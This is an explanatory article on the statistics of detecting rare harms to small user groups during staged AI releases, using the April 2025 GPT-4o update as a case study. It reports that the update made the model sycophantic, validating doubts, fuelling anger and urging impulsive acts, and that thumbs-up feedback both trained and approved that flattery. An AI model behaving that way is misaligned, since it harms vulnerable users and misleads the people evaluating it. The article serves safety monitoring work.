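# Detecting rare harms to small groups of users in the early days of an AI system's release

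## What early monitoring sees, and how a harm can escape it

Early monitoring of an AI system means watching how the system behaves, and what happens to the people who use it, in the first hours, days or weeks after a new model or an update reaches them. Companies that run large online services often give a new version to a small share of users first, watch the results, and then decide whether to expand the release, hold it or withdraw it. When they decide, they may have evidence from only a few thousand people, most of whom have used the new version for a day. If it seriously harms one user in fifty thousand, the records may contain no trace of the harm, or only one puzzling complaint.

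Tests before release cannot establish whether an AI system will cause rare harms to small groups of users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons. Developers run most such tests in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

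### The vocabulary of a gradual release

A staged rollout releases a change to successively larger shares of users, with a decision before each increase. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for this at the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20% and 50%, and to everyone on the fifth day. Until that last step, a control group of equal size keeps the old version. A chatbot company with one million users could use the same stages for an update meant to make replies warmer, giving it to 10,000 users first.

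An A/B test randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares outcomes, such as how often each group presses the thumbs-down button. It can run before or during a staged rollout. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, teams use a standard A/B test to judge once, at the end, whether a feature is a success, and a staged rollout to check continuously whether it is doing damage. *SQR* (2018) describes how LinkedIn combines both aims in a single release, with a first phase to limit risk and a later one to measure precisely.

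Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, measured in users, conversations or another unit. If the warmer chatbot can do damage only when somebody asks about dieting, and its 10,000 users hold 300 conversations about dieting, the exposure is 300 conversations. A subgroup is a set of users who share a recorded feature or a trait that the monitor cannot observe directly. The company can list its users who write in Portuguese, but probably not those recovering from an eating disorder.

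Some of those recovering users would have received a bad answer about fasting from the old chatbot too. An outcome's background rate is how often it occurs without the new version, and vaccine monitors have long had to account for it. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, would appear within six weeks by coincidence. About eight reports in that period would therefore be expected even if the vaccine were harmless.

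A false alarm is a signal of harm when the harm being tested for is absent. Suppose the warmer chatbot gives exactly the same dieting advice as the old one but is released in the first week of January. People ask more dieting questions that week, so the number of bad answers rises, and a comparison with December signals a harm that the update did not cause. Vaccine monitors have the same problem when they compare new reports with historical rates. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that this method wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccine is not thought to cause. Running a control group during the same week removes much of the problem, because the increase in dieting questions affects both groups.

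Power is the probability that a test signals a harm of a stated size when the harm exists. If the warmer chatbot doubles the rate of complaints, and the test would detect this in 80 out of 100 repetitions of the stage, its power against a doubling is 80%. Power depends on the size of the harm and the outcome measured, so a test with excellent power to detect an increase in complaints may have none to detect an injury that nobody complains about.

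### Four ways to miss a harm

Suppose the warmer chatbot harms 100 of its one million users, all of them recovering from an eating disorder, and the company checks for harm when the 1% stage ends.

The first stage of a release may include none of the affected users. If there are 100 of them and each has a 99% chance of being outside the first stage, the chance that all of them are outside is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A larger random sample reduces this chance, but adding more people from outside the affected group does not. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a company tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in all of them, the feature may hurt a population that the test barely included.

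Staff who test a product are also a sample of its users, and an unusual one. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The bug made the model lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed that reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version did not catch it. The bug reduced the quality of programming help and did not put anyone's safety at risk, but a safety fault could go unnoticed in the same way if it occurred only under similarly narrow conditions.

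The overall average can also hide a harm when the affected users are in the sample. Suppose the first stage has 10,000 users, including ten affected users who all press thumbs-down. Those ten responses move the overall rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than the chance variation in a rate of 2% measured on that many people. More data reduces the chance variation, but the harm stays diluted until someone looks at the affected users separately. Three changes degraded Anthropic's programming tool that spring. Each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and the combined effect looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Its engineers at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

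A harm can also occur openly and be missed because nobody measures or reports it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) separates information about usage, such as logs and feedback, from information about impacts and incidents. A log can show that the chatbot praised a three-day fast, but not whether the user went through with it. And often nobody has searched the log. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Giving the product to ten times as many users does not help detect an outcome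 that no one records, and software that does search for it makes errors.

Finally, the harm may take longer to appear than the observation lasts. Observing 10,000 users for one day or 1,000 users for ten days gives 10,000 user-days, but only the longer observation can reveal a harm that begins on the fifth day of use. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The chatbot may correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then fail many messages later. OpenAI has also described risk that becomes clear only over time, from signals scattered across otherwise ordinary conversations. For medicines in long-term use, the US FDA's guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* bases the amount of safety data a drug needs partly on the length of exposure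 and the timing of adverse events.

The example schedule from Uber is poorly suited to slow harms. Each stage lasts a day, which is long enough to count app crashes or failed logins, two of the example's metrics. On the fifth day everyone has the feature, so if a harm surfaces in the second week, there is no control group left for comparison. Adapting these methods to AI models may take more than new settings. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on gradual releases has dealt with software judged by engagement or system metrics, and that there has been little formal work on applying it to models whose inputs keep shifting.

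### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It also gives an unusually frank account of what the company had checked.

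The update combined several changes, intended in part to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

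OpenAI put the candidate through four kinds of checks before launch. Offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Experienced staff talked with the model to judge how it felt in use. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and scored the results on aggregate measures: thumbs up or down, preferences between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns.

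The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they worried more about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and both accounts agree that it launched the model on the basis of the favourable numbers from users.

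The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

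OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments. It would sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

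Of the four ways to miss a harm, this was mainly a failure to measure. The users in the A/B test saw the new behaviour and approved of it, so a test on a thousand times as many people, scored on the same thumbs ratings and return visits, would probably have given the same favourable result with a smaller margin of error. The measurement was also biased in favour of the flattery, since thumbs-up ratings had helped to train it and then helped it pass the test. Delay also played a part, although the flattery itself was obvious to many users within a weekend. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

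The episode is much weaker evidence about small groups. OpenAI did not publish the size of the A/B test or a breakdown of its results by type of user, so we cannot tell whether the sample lacked a vulnerable minority or an average concealed that minority's results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. But the faulty update was live for only a few days, and those cases do not isolate its effect. They also report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI restored. An A/B test against the March version could have shown only how much worse the April update was.

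### Rare among what?

A harm is rare when it affects a small fraction of users or of conversations, and the two fractions can differ widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 weekly users would contain about seven such people, and a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. The share of users also depends on the period measured. Over a month, the share with at least one such message will be higher than 0.07%, unless the same people send them every week.

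An infrastructure fault at Anthropic shows how the same event can look negligible or widespread, depending on whether one counts requests or users. In August 2025 some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers, which degraded the responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the share of requests affected at 0.8% initially and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, because people send many messages and each one could meet the fault. The fault also affected some users more than others, because a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next one. Messages from one person also resemble each other for more ordinary reasons, and Zhao and colleagues found that a test that treats them as independent raises too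 many false alarms.

None of these percentages measures how many people were harmed. The 0.07% are users who show possible signs of a crisis, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI separately counts responses that fall short of its desired behaviour, but the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Counting bad responses also differs from counting harmed people, because one user may shrug off a harmful response while another comes to harm through two hundred replies that a reviewer would each pass. Early monitoring mostly counts responses because they can be inspected the same day. To count the people a chatbot harmed, a monitor needs to learn what happened to users after the conversation, and how many of those harmed would have come to the same harm without the chatbot.

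## What a small sample can rule out

Suppose the company with the warmer chatbot finishes its first stage of 10,000 users and finds no harm to any of them. This result is reassuring only if the company would probably have found harm had the update been harmful.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Let π be the share of users who belong to an at-risk subgroup, and let p be the probability that the update harms a member of it during the stage. Assume for now that the update harms nobody else, that the company chooses its first users at random, and that it recognises every harm. A randomly chosen user comes to harm with probability πp, and escapes with probability 1 − πp. If the n users in the stage are independent, so that one user's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that all of them escape is

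(1 − πp)^n.

If people recovering from an eating disorder make up 1% of users and the update harms 1% of them, then πp, the share of all users harmed, is 1 in 10,000. A stage of 10,000 users would contain one harmed person on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Releasing the update to all one million users would harm about 100 people.

The formula depends only on the product πp, so the chance is the same 37% as in the earlier example, where the update harmed every member of a subgroup a hundred times smaller. Here, though, the sample contains about 100 members of the subgroup, and a clean stage means that by chance none of them was harmed.

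### The upper bound after zero events

In practice the company does not know the harm rate and has to reason backwards from the clean result. Let u be the rate at which a clean stage would occur just 5% of the time, so that (1 − u)^n = 0.05. Solving for u gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small trials of new treatments. This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval: at any higher rate, more than 95% of such stages would have contained at least one event. For small u, the natural logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so u is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

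Medical writers usually credit the rule to "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. But Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, date its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues advised using it for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

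If none of the stage's 10,000 users is harmed, including the 100 subgroup members, the bound is 0.03% for all users and about 3% for the subgroup. Each bound is the rate at which about three people in the stage would be harmed on average. A company that publishes only the first figure tells subgroup members very little about their own risk, which could be a hundred times that figure. Even if the company cannot identify the members, it can calculate their bound by dividing the overall bound by the subgroup's share of users, provided it has a good estimate of that share.

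The table shows the same calculation for stages of different sizes, assuming the subgroup makes up 1% of users and has a harm rate of 1%. The last two columns give the 95% upper bounds the company could claim if it saw no harm.

| Users in the stage | Subgroup members | Expected harmed users | Chance of seeing none | Bound for all users | Bound for the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.3% | 26% |
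| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 3 | 5% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.006% | 0.6% |

The company needs 299 members, and therefore about 30,000 users, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an event that occurs at a rate of 1%. Vaccine researchers plan trials in the same way. *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children* calculates that an adverse event affecting 1 child in 100 has a 63.4% chance of appearing among 100 subjects and a 95.1% chance among 300.

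If the company follows Uber's example schedule, its second stage covers 5% of users, or 50,000 people. That stage will almost certainly contain a case, and it will harm about five people on average. A single case may not reveal much unless the company also knows the background rate.

### "No harm observed", "below a stated rate" and "safe"

"We observed no harm" describes the company's records, and it would be true even if nobody had looked for harm. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

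The claim that the update harms fewer than 0.03% of users, with 95% confidence, is stronger and depends on the assumptions above. If the company's checks recognise only half of the harmed users, the bound doubles to 0.06%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that AI developers should publish such bounds alongside their safety tests. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, a perfect score supports the claim that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%.

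Calling the update safe means judging that any remaining harm is acceptable. A rate of 0.03% would mean 300 people in a million. A company might accept 300 confusing answers, but could hardly accept 300 people relapsing into an eating disorder.

A 95% confidence bound also does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it. How much a clean result should change a monitor's estimate depends on how much more likely that result is under one hypothesis than another. Suppose a stage includes 10,000 users, and the monitor thinks it equally likely that the update harms 1 user in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. The chance of a clean stage is 37% at the higher rate and 61% at the lower, so after a clean stage the monitor should still give the higher rate a probability of about 38%. If exactly one user were harmed, that probability would rise from 50% to only 55%. Either result therefore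 does little to distinguish the two rates.

It is also a mistake to treat the bound as an estimate of the harm rate. Suppose the company tracks ten separate subgroups, with 100 members of each in the first stage, and sees no harm in any of them. If it assumes the upper bound of 3% for each subgroup, it will plan as though the update harmed 30 of those 1,000 people. But zero events among 1,000 people gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or three people. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds in this way when analysts combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid rather than conservative". It says analysts should start with a probability distribution that reflects everything they know about the risk, update it with the data, and base the decision on the whole updated distribution. That seems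 right for a decision about widening access, but somebody has to defend the starting distribution, and a company eager to release has an incentive to choose a favourable one.

### Many conversations from one person

The calculations so far count users. Companies often have far more conversations than users, but putting the number of conversations into the formula would overstate what the sample can rule out. A person who asks about fasting ten times brings the same history to each conversation, probably phrases the question in a similar way, and may have a chatbot that remembers the earlier answers. If the first nine answers were harmless, the tenth probably will be too, so it adds less information than an answer to a new user would.

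The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. At zero, two conversations from one user are no more alike than conversations from different users. At one, all of a user's conversations turn out the same way. If each user has m conversations, the variance of their total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times an individual variance. Dividing by the variance of m independent conversations gives the design effect,

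1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. If 1,000 users hold ten conversations each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 1,800 rather than 10,000. With the smaller sample size, the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 0.03% of conversations to about 0.17%.

Kaur points out that the design effect corrects for variance and only approximates the probability of seeing no events. A more exact method, the beta-binomial model, gives each user a risk drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. With the same inputs, it gives a bound of about 0.10%. The simple correction is therefore too severe in this example, but the uncorrected bound is still too low by a factor of more than three. The company cannot estimate ρ for a harm it has never seen, so the cautious course is to count users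 and report that none of 1,000 came to harm, which bounds the rate at 0.3% of users.

When a company examines several conversations from each user, its chance of seeing a harm depends on how the risk is spread across users. Suppose 0.1% of all conversations are harmful, and the company examines ten from each of 1,000 randomly chosen users. If every conversation carries the same risk, the chance that all 10,000 are harmless is less than 1 in 20,000. If instead one user in a thousand receives a harmful answer every time and the others never do, the chance that all 10,000 are harmless is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If the company examined one conversation from each of 10,000 randomly chosen users, the two cases would be indistinguishable, because each conversation would independently have a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

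Differences in risk between users can also matter when the set of users is fixed and each person's risk is known. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), which aims to predict failures at larger query volumes from small tests, gives the general formula. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of every query's probability of not failing. If exactly one person in a stage of 10,000 is certain to be harmed and everyone else is immune, the average risk is 1 in 10,000, but the chance of seeing no harm is zero, instead of the 37% it would be if everyone had the same risk. When every individual risk is small, the product depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks, so the average rate is again enough to calculate it.

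### Many answers to one prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one good answer to a prompt does not show that the next will be good. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models risky prompts derived from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. In the first round, each model answered each prompt three times, and an automated judge labelled the responses. In the second round, each model answered the same prompts between 20 and 100 times, depending on the temperature, which controls how random its word choice is.

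In the first round, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. By the exact formula above, three clean answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, while 100 clean answers lower that limit to about 3%. In the second round, failures appeared on prompts that had looked clean, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate took about 20 to 50 answers to stabilize. Failures persisted at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. In a separate calibration run at that setting, one model failed about 5.5% of the time.

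Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk, but this is true only of some measurements. The share of prompts with no observed failure tends to fall as testers collect more answers, because an intermittent fault has more chances to appear. The average failure rate over many prompts is not biased in this way. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater's fuller account, reports that this average was already above zero with a single answer per prompt in the calibration run. Testers can therefore estimate how often a model fails from one answer to each of many prompts, but they cannot identify which prompts are reliably safe. The rates also depend heavily on the definition of failure. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time at temperature zero, but its failure rate was 7.8% when the count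 also included nonsense and failures to refuse.

An earlier experiment found similar instability in refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received different labels (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across the 20 runs, though some of those differences were errors by the automated judge. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the label for a single answer matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. None of the prompts about self-harm fell below Larsen's stability threshold, but there were only 15 of them, and zero out of 15 is consistent with up to 18% of such prompts being unstable.

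During a staged rollout, the company could run prompts from real conversations about dieting through the new model many times each to learn whether a harmless answer was typical or lucky. But answers to the same prompt form a cluster, just as one user's conversations do, so 100 answers to each of three prompts can't replace answers to prompts from 300 different people.

Testers also have to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew harmful output when the model answered each prompt five times. From these figures, readers can estimate the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. They can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience, because the documentation omits the number of harmful responses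 to each of the four prompts.

### Early users and short observation

All the bounds so far assume that the first users are a random sample of the eventual ones. An opt-in trial, such as the "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after the sycophancy episode, breaks that assumption. Hammad and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where people who volunteer for a study may be more health-conscious or more seriously ill than other patients.

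Suppose people recovering from an eating disorder make up 1% of all users but only 0.2% of volunteers. A stage of 10,000 volunteers then includes about 20 of them, instead of the 100 expected in a representative sample. At a harm rate of 1%, the chance that none of them is harmed rises from 37% to 82%, and a result of no harms would not rule out a rate as high as 14% in the subgroup. The company could correct this shortage by recruiting more people from the subgroup, if it could identify them. The problem would be harder to fix if those who volunteer were further along in their recovery than those who don't. The volunteers might then be at lower risk, and a harm-free result among them, however many there were, would not put an upper limit on the risk to the others. Kaur notes more generally that zero events in one population place no upper limit on the rate in another unless some further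 assumption connects the two.

Choosing accounts at random removes the bias from volunteering, but not every difference between early and later users. Somebody who opens the chatbot every day will appear in a one-day stage, while somebody who uses it on one random day a week has a one in seven chance of appearing. A one-day sample therefore contains too many heavy users and too few occasional ones, though this may help the company find harms that come from constant use. People may also use the chatbot differently in January than in June. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can reduce the mismatch between test queries and real ones, but cannot account for changes over time.

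A short stage also limits which harms the bound covers. After one day without an event, it covers only harm that appears on the first day of use. For harm that begins later, n is zero and the formula gives no bound. If the company later follows the users for two weeks, but only 1,000 of the 10,000 remain under observation throughout, the bound on harm within two weeks is 0.3%, not 0.03%.

Even that figure assumes that the other 9,000 left for reasons unrelated to harm. Hammad and colleagues warn that patients may leave a trial because of the outcome under study. A person the chatbot encouraged to fast may delete the app or become too ill to use it. Either way, they will look the same in the usage log as someone who lost interest.

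## How an average hides a harmed subgroup

Suppose the company with the warmer chatbot chooses its first users at random, keeps them all under observation and recognises every harm. It can still miss that the update harms a subgroup if it compares only the overall results of users with and without the update.

### Two hypotheses about harm

Each user has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the update and Y(0) without it. The average effect is the mean difference between them over all users, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one user, but random assignment makes the users with and without the update alike apart from chance, so the difference between the two groups' observed means is a fair estimate of the average effect. A subgroup effect is the same mean difference taken within one subgroup. If a higher outcome is worse, as with a harm rate or a distress score, a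 positive effect means harm.

A monitor can choose between two null hypotheses, the claims that a test treats as true until the data contradict them. "No harm on average" means that the average effect is zero or below, and "no group is harmed" means that every subgroup effect is zero or below. The second implies the first, because the average effect is the mean of the subgroup effects, weighted by each subgroup's share of users. But the average effect can be zero or below even when the effect on one subgroup is above zero.

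*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two groups of equal size and opposite effects. Suppose the update raises distress scores by two points for half the users and lowers them by two points for the other half. The average effect is zero, so the hypothesis of "no harm on average" is true even though half the users are worse off. A test of that hypothesis with a 5% false-alarm probability will give no signal at least 95% of the time, however many users are included.

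Some tests that look suitable don't test whether a subgroup was harmed. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes the Gail–Simon test for treatments that may help one sex and hurt the other. Its null hypothesis is that the effect has the same direction in both groups, which would be true of an update that harmed both. Another common null hypothesis is that the treatment changed nobody's outcome. *ATHOS* (2026) points out that this can be false when the average effect in the subgroup is zero, for instance if a treatment doubles the spread of outcomes without changing their mean. Rejecting it therefore shows that the treatment changed someone's outcome, but not that the group is worse off on average.

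### Dilution

Let a subgroup make up a share π of users, and let the update raise its harm rate by δ and leave everyone else's unchanged. The average effect is then

π × δ + (1 − π) × 0 = πδ.

Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, saw this with AI-written summaries of product reviews. The effect was 0.20% among the 34% of customers who encountered the summaries, but about 0.07% across all customers in the experiment. Many features reach far fewer people. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) reports that some search-engine features at Microsoft affect less than 0.1% of traffic. For any feature that reached less than 20% of traffic, Microsoft required teams to also analyse the affected traffic separately.

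The formula can give the wrong answer when each user's outcome is an average over several sessions. In an example from Deng and Hu, one user saves 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions, and another saves 20 milliseconds in one of ten. Their average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the mean over the two users is 26. Multiplying the mean saving in affected sessions (60) by the mean share of sessions affected (30%) gives only 18, because the user with the larger saving also had the larger share of affected sessions. A chatbot company could underestimate harm in the same way if the users who suffer most from each bad conversation also have the highest share of bad conversations.

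Dilution greatly increases the number of users a test needs. If the outcome has standard deviation σ and each arm of the experiment has n users, the difference between the arms has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a one-sided 5% test to have 80% power, the true difference d must be about 2.49 standard errors, so each arm needs

n = 12.4σ²/d².

This number is N when the update affects everyone by δ. If the update affects only the subgroup, d falls to πδ and an aggregate test needs N/π² users in each arm. A test within the subgroup still needs N members in each arm, and the company has to enrol about N/π users per arm to find them. Both results assume that outcomes vary about as much inside the subgroup as outside it. For a 10% subgroup, the aggregate test needs 100N users in each arm, and the subgroup test requires enrolling about 10N.

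Medical researchers know these ratios from trials of drugs that work only in patients with a particular biomarker. Simon, in *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials*, gives the example of a drug that halves the death rate among the 25% of patients who carry the marker. A trial of 107 carriers has 90% power. A trial of 427 patients with and without the marker includes about the same number of carriers but has only 45% power. If the drug also cut the death rate of non-carriers by 20%, the larger trial's power would rise to 92.5%, so the loss of power depends on how the drug affects non-carriers.

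### A subgroup of 1%

Now suppose 1% of the chatbot's users belong to a subgroup the company can identify. The update raises their harm rate from 1% to 2%, while everyone else's stays at 1%. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 1,800 subgroup members in each arm. That is six times the 300 or so needed to be fairly sure of seeing one case, because the test has to distinguish the extra cases from the background rate.

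The company needs about 180,000 users an arm to find 1,800 subgroup members in each by random selection. If it ignores the subgroup and compares everyone, it has to distinguish a 1.01% rate from a 1% rate, which takes about 12 million users an arm. Dividing 1,800 by π² would give 18 million. The true figure is lower because a 2% rate has a larger variance than a 1% rate, which raises the number needed to compare 2% with 1% but hardly affects the aggregate comparison. Simon's formula includes a correction factor for this.

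The aggregate test is impossible because the company has only one million users. On Uber's example schedule, the subgroup test first becomes possible at the stage that covers 20% of users, with about 2,000 subgroup members receiving the update and 2,000 in the control group. By the end of that stage, the update would have caused about 20 extra cases of harm among members.

A very small benefit to everyone else would hide the harm completely. If the update also lowered the harm rate among the other 99% of users from 1% to 0.99%, the average effect would be practically zero.

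Dilution matters much less when the outcome seldom occurs outside the subgroup. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* explains that, for rare events, the variance of the difference between two arms' event counts is roughly the total number of events in both. People the treatment cannot affect therefore add noise only through the events they would have anyway. In the example, about 99% of the background cases come from outside the subgroup. The company could avoid most of that noise by counting something narrower, such as replies that recommend fasting to a person who has mentioned an eating disorder. The aggregate count would then be nearly as informative as a count within the subgroup, without requiring a list of its members.

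### A trial that rarely stops

Adam and colleagues simulated a trial in which a treatment harms a minority and has no effect on anyone else. The trial enrols 2,000 participants, half of whom receive the treatment, and checks for harm once, at the midpoint. When the minority is 10% of participants and the treatment worsens their outcomes by one standard deviation, the trial stops early less than 20% of the time. An effect that large would move a typical member of the minority from the middle of the range of outcomes to about the worst sixth.

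The check divides the observed difference between the arms by its standard error to get a z-score, and stops the trial if the score exceeds 2.37. A single test would use 1.645, but a trial that tests more than once needs a stricter bound at the early check. Averaged over all participants, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. At the midpoint each arm has 500 people, so the standard error is √(2/500), or 0.063 standard deviations, which makes the expected z-score 0.1/0.063, or 1.58. Chance moves the score by about one unit in either direction, so it exceeds 2.37 roughly one time in five, close to the simulated result.

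If the trial compared only members of the minority, it would have 50 in each arm. The standard error would rise to 0.2, but the effect would be a full standard deviation. The expected z-score would therefore be 5, and the trial would almost always stop.

The simulation measures how often the trial stops early, not how often it ever detects the harm. A single test on all 2,000 participants at the end would detect the harm about 70% of the time, but by then 100 members of the minority would have received the treatment. The simulation also assumes that the majority gets no benefit. If the treatment benefited the other 90% by only 0.11 standard deviations, it would cancel the harm in the average, and neither the early stopping check nor the final test would be likely to detect a problem.

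Adam and colleagues analysed a real experiment from 2022, in which a technology company gave a software update to about half of 500,000 users and recorded a measure of bad user experience. The update made the experience much worse in one of eight geographic regions, slightly worse in three and better in two, with no significant effect in the other two. With a check after every 20,000 users, a test on everyone would have detected the harm and stopped the experiment after 60,000 users, later than a test on the worst region alone, which would have stopped it after 40,000. Half the regions were worse off, so this harm was easier to detect than one confined to 1% of users. Adam and colleagues had to look for the affected regions in the data, and their paper proposes a method called CLASH for doing so when nobody has named the group beforehand.

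### How small a group should count

Adam and colleagues argue that an experiment should stop if it harms any group, even if it does no harm on average. Taken literally, this rule would block almost every update. If the company sorts its users by country, language, age and favourite topics, it will soon have groups of a dozen people, and the update will have made some of those groups worse off. At the extreme, each group is one person, and the update fails if a single user gets a worse answer than the old chatbot would have given.

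Nobody could check whether an update met that limiting standard. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that the share of individuals whom a change harms is generally impossible to measure, even with unlimited data from a randomised experiment. Take the subgroup whose harm rate rises from 1% to 2%. If everyone the old version would have harmed is still harmed, the update harms 1% of members. If it spares all of those people and harms others instead, it harms 2%. Both cases produce the same data. A subgroup effect is an average, so some members may be worse off even when the effect is zero. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) narrows the range of possible shares by assuming limits on how closely a person's outcomes under the two versions are correlated, but the experiment cannot confirm this assumption because each person's outcome is observed under only one version.

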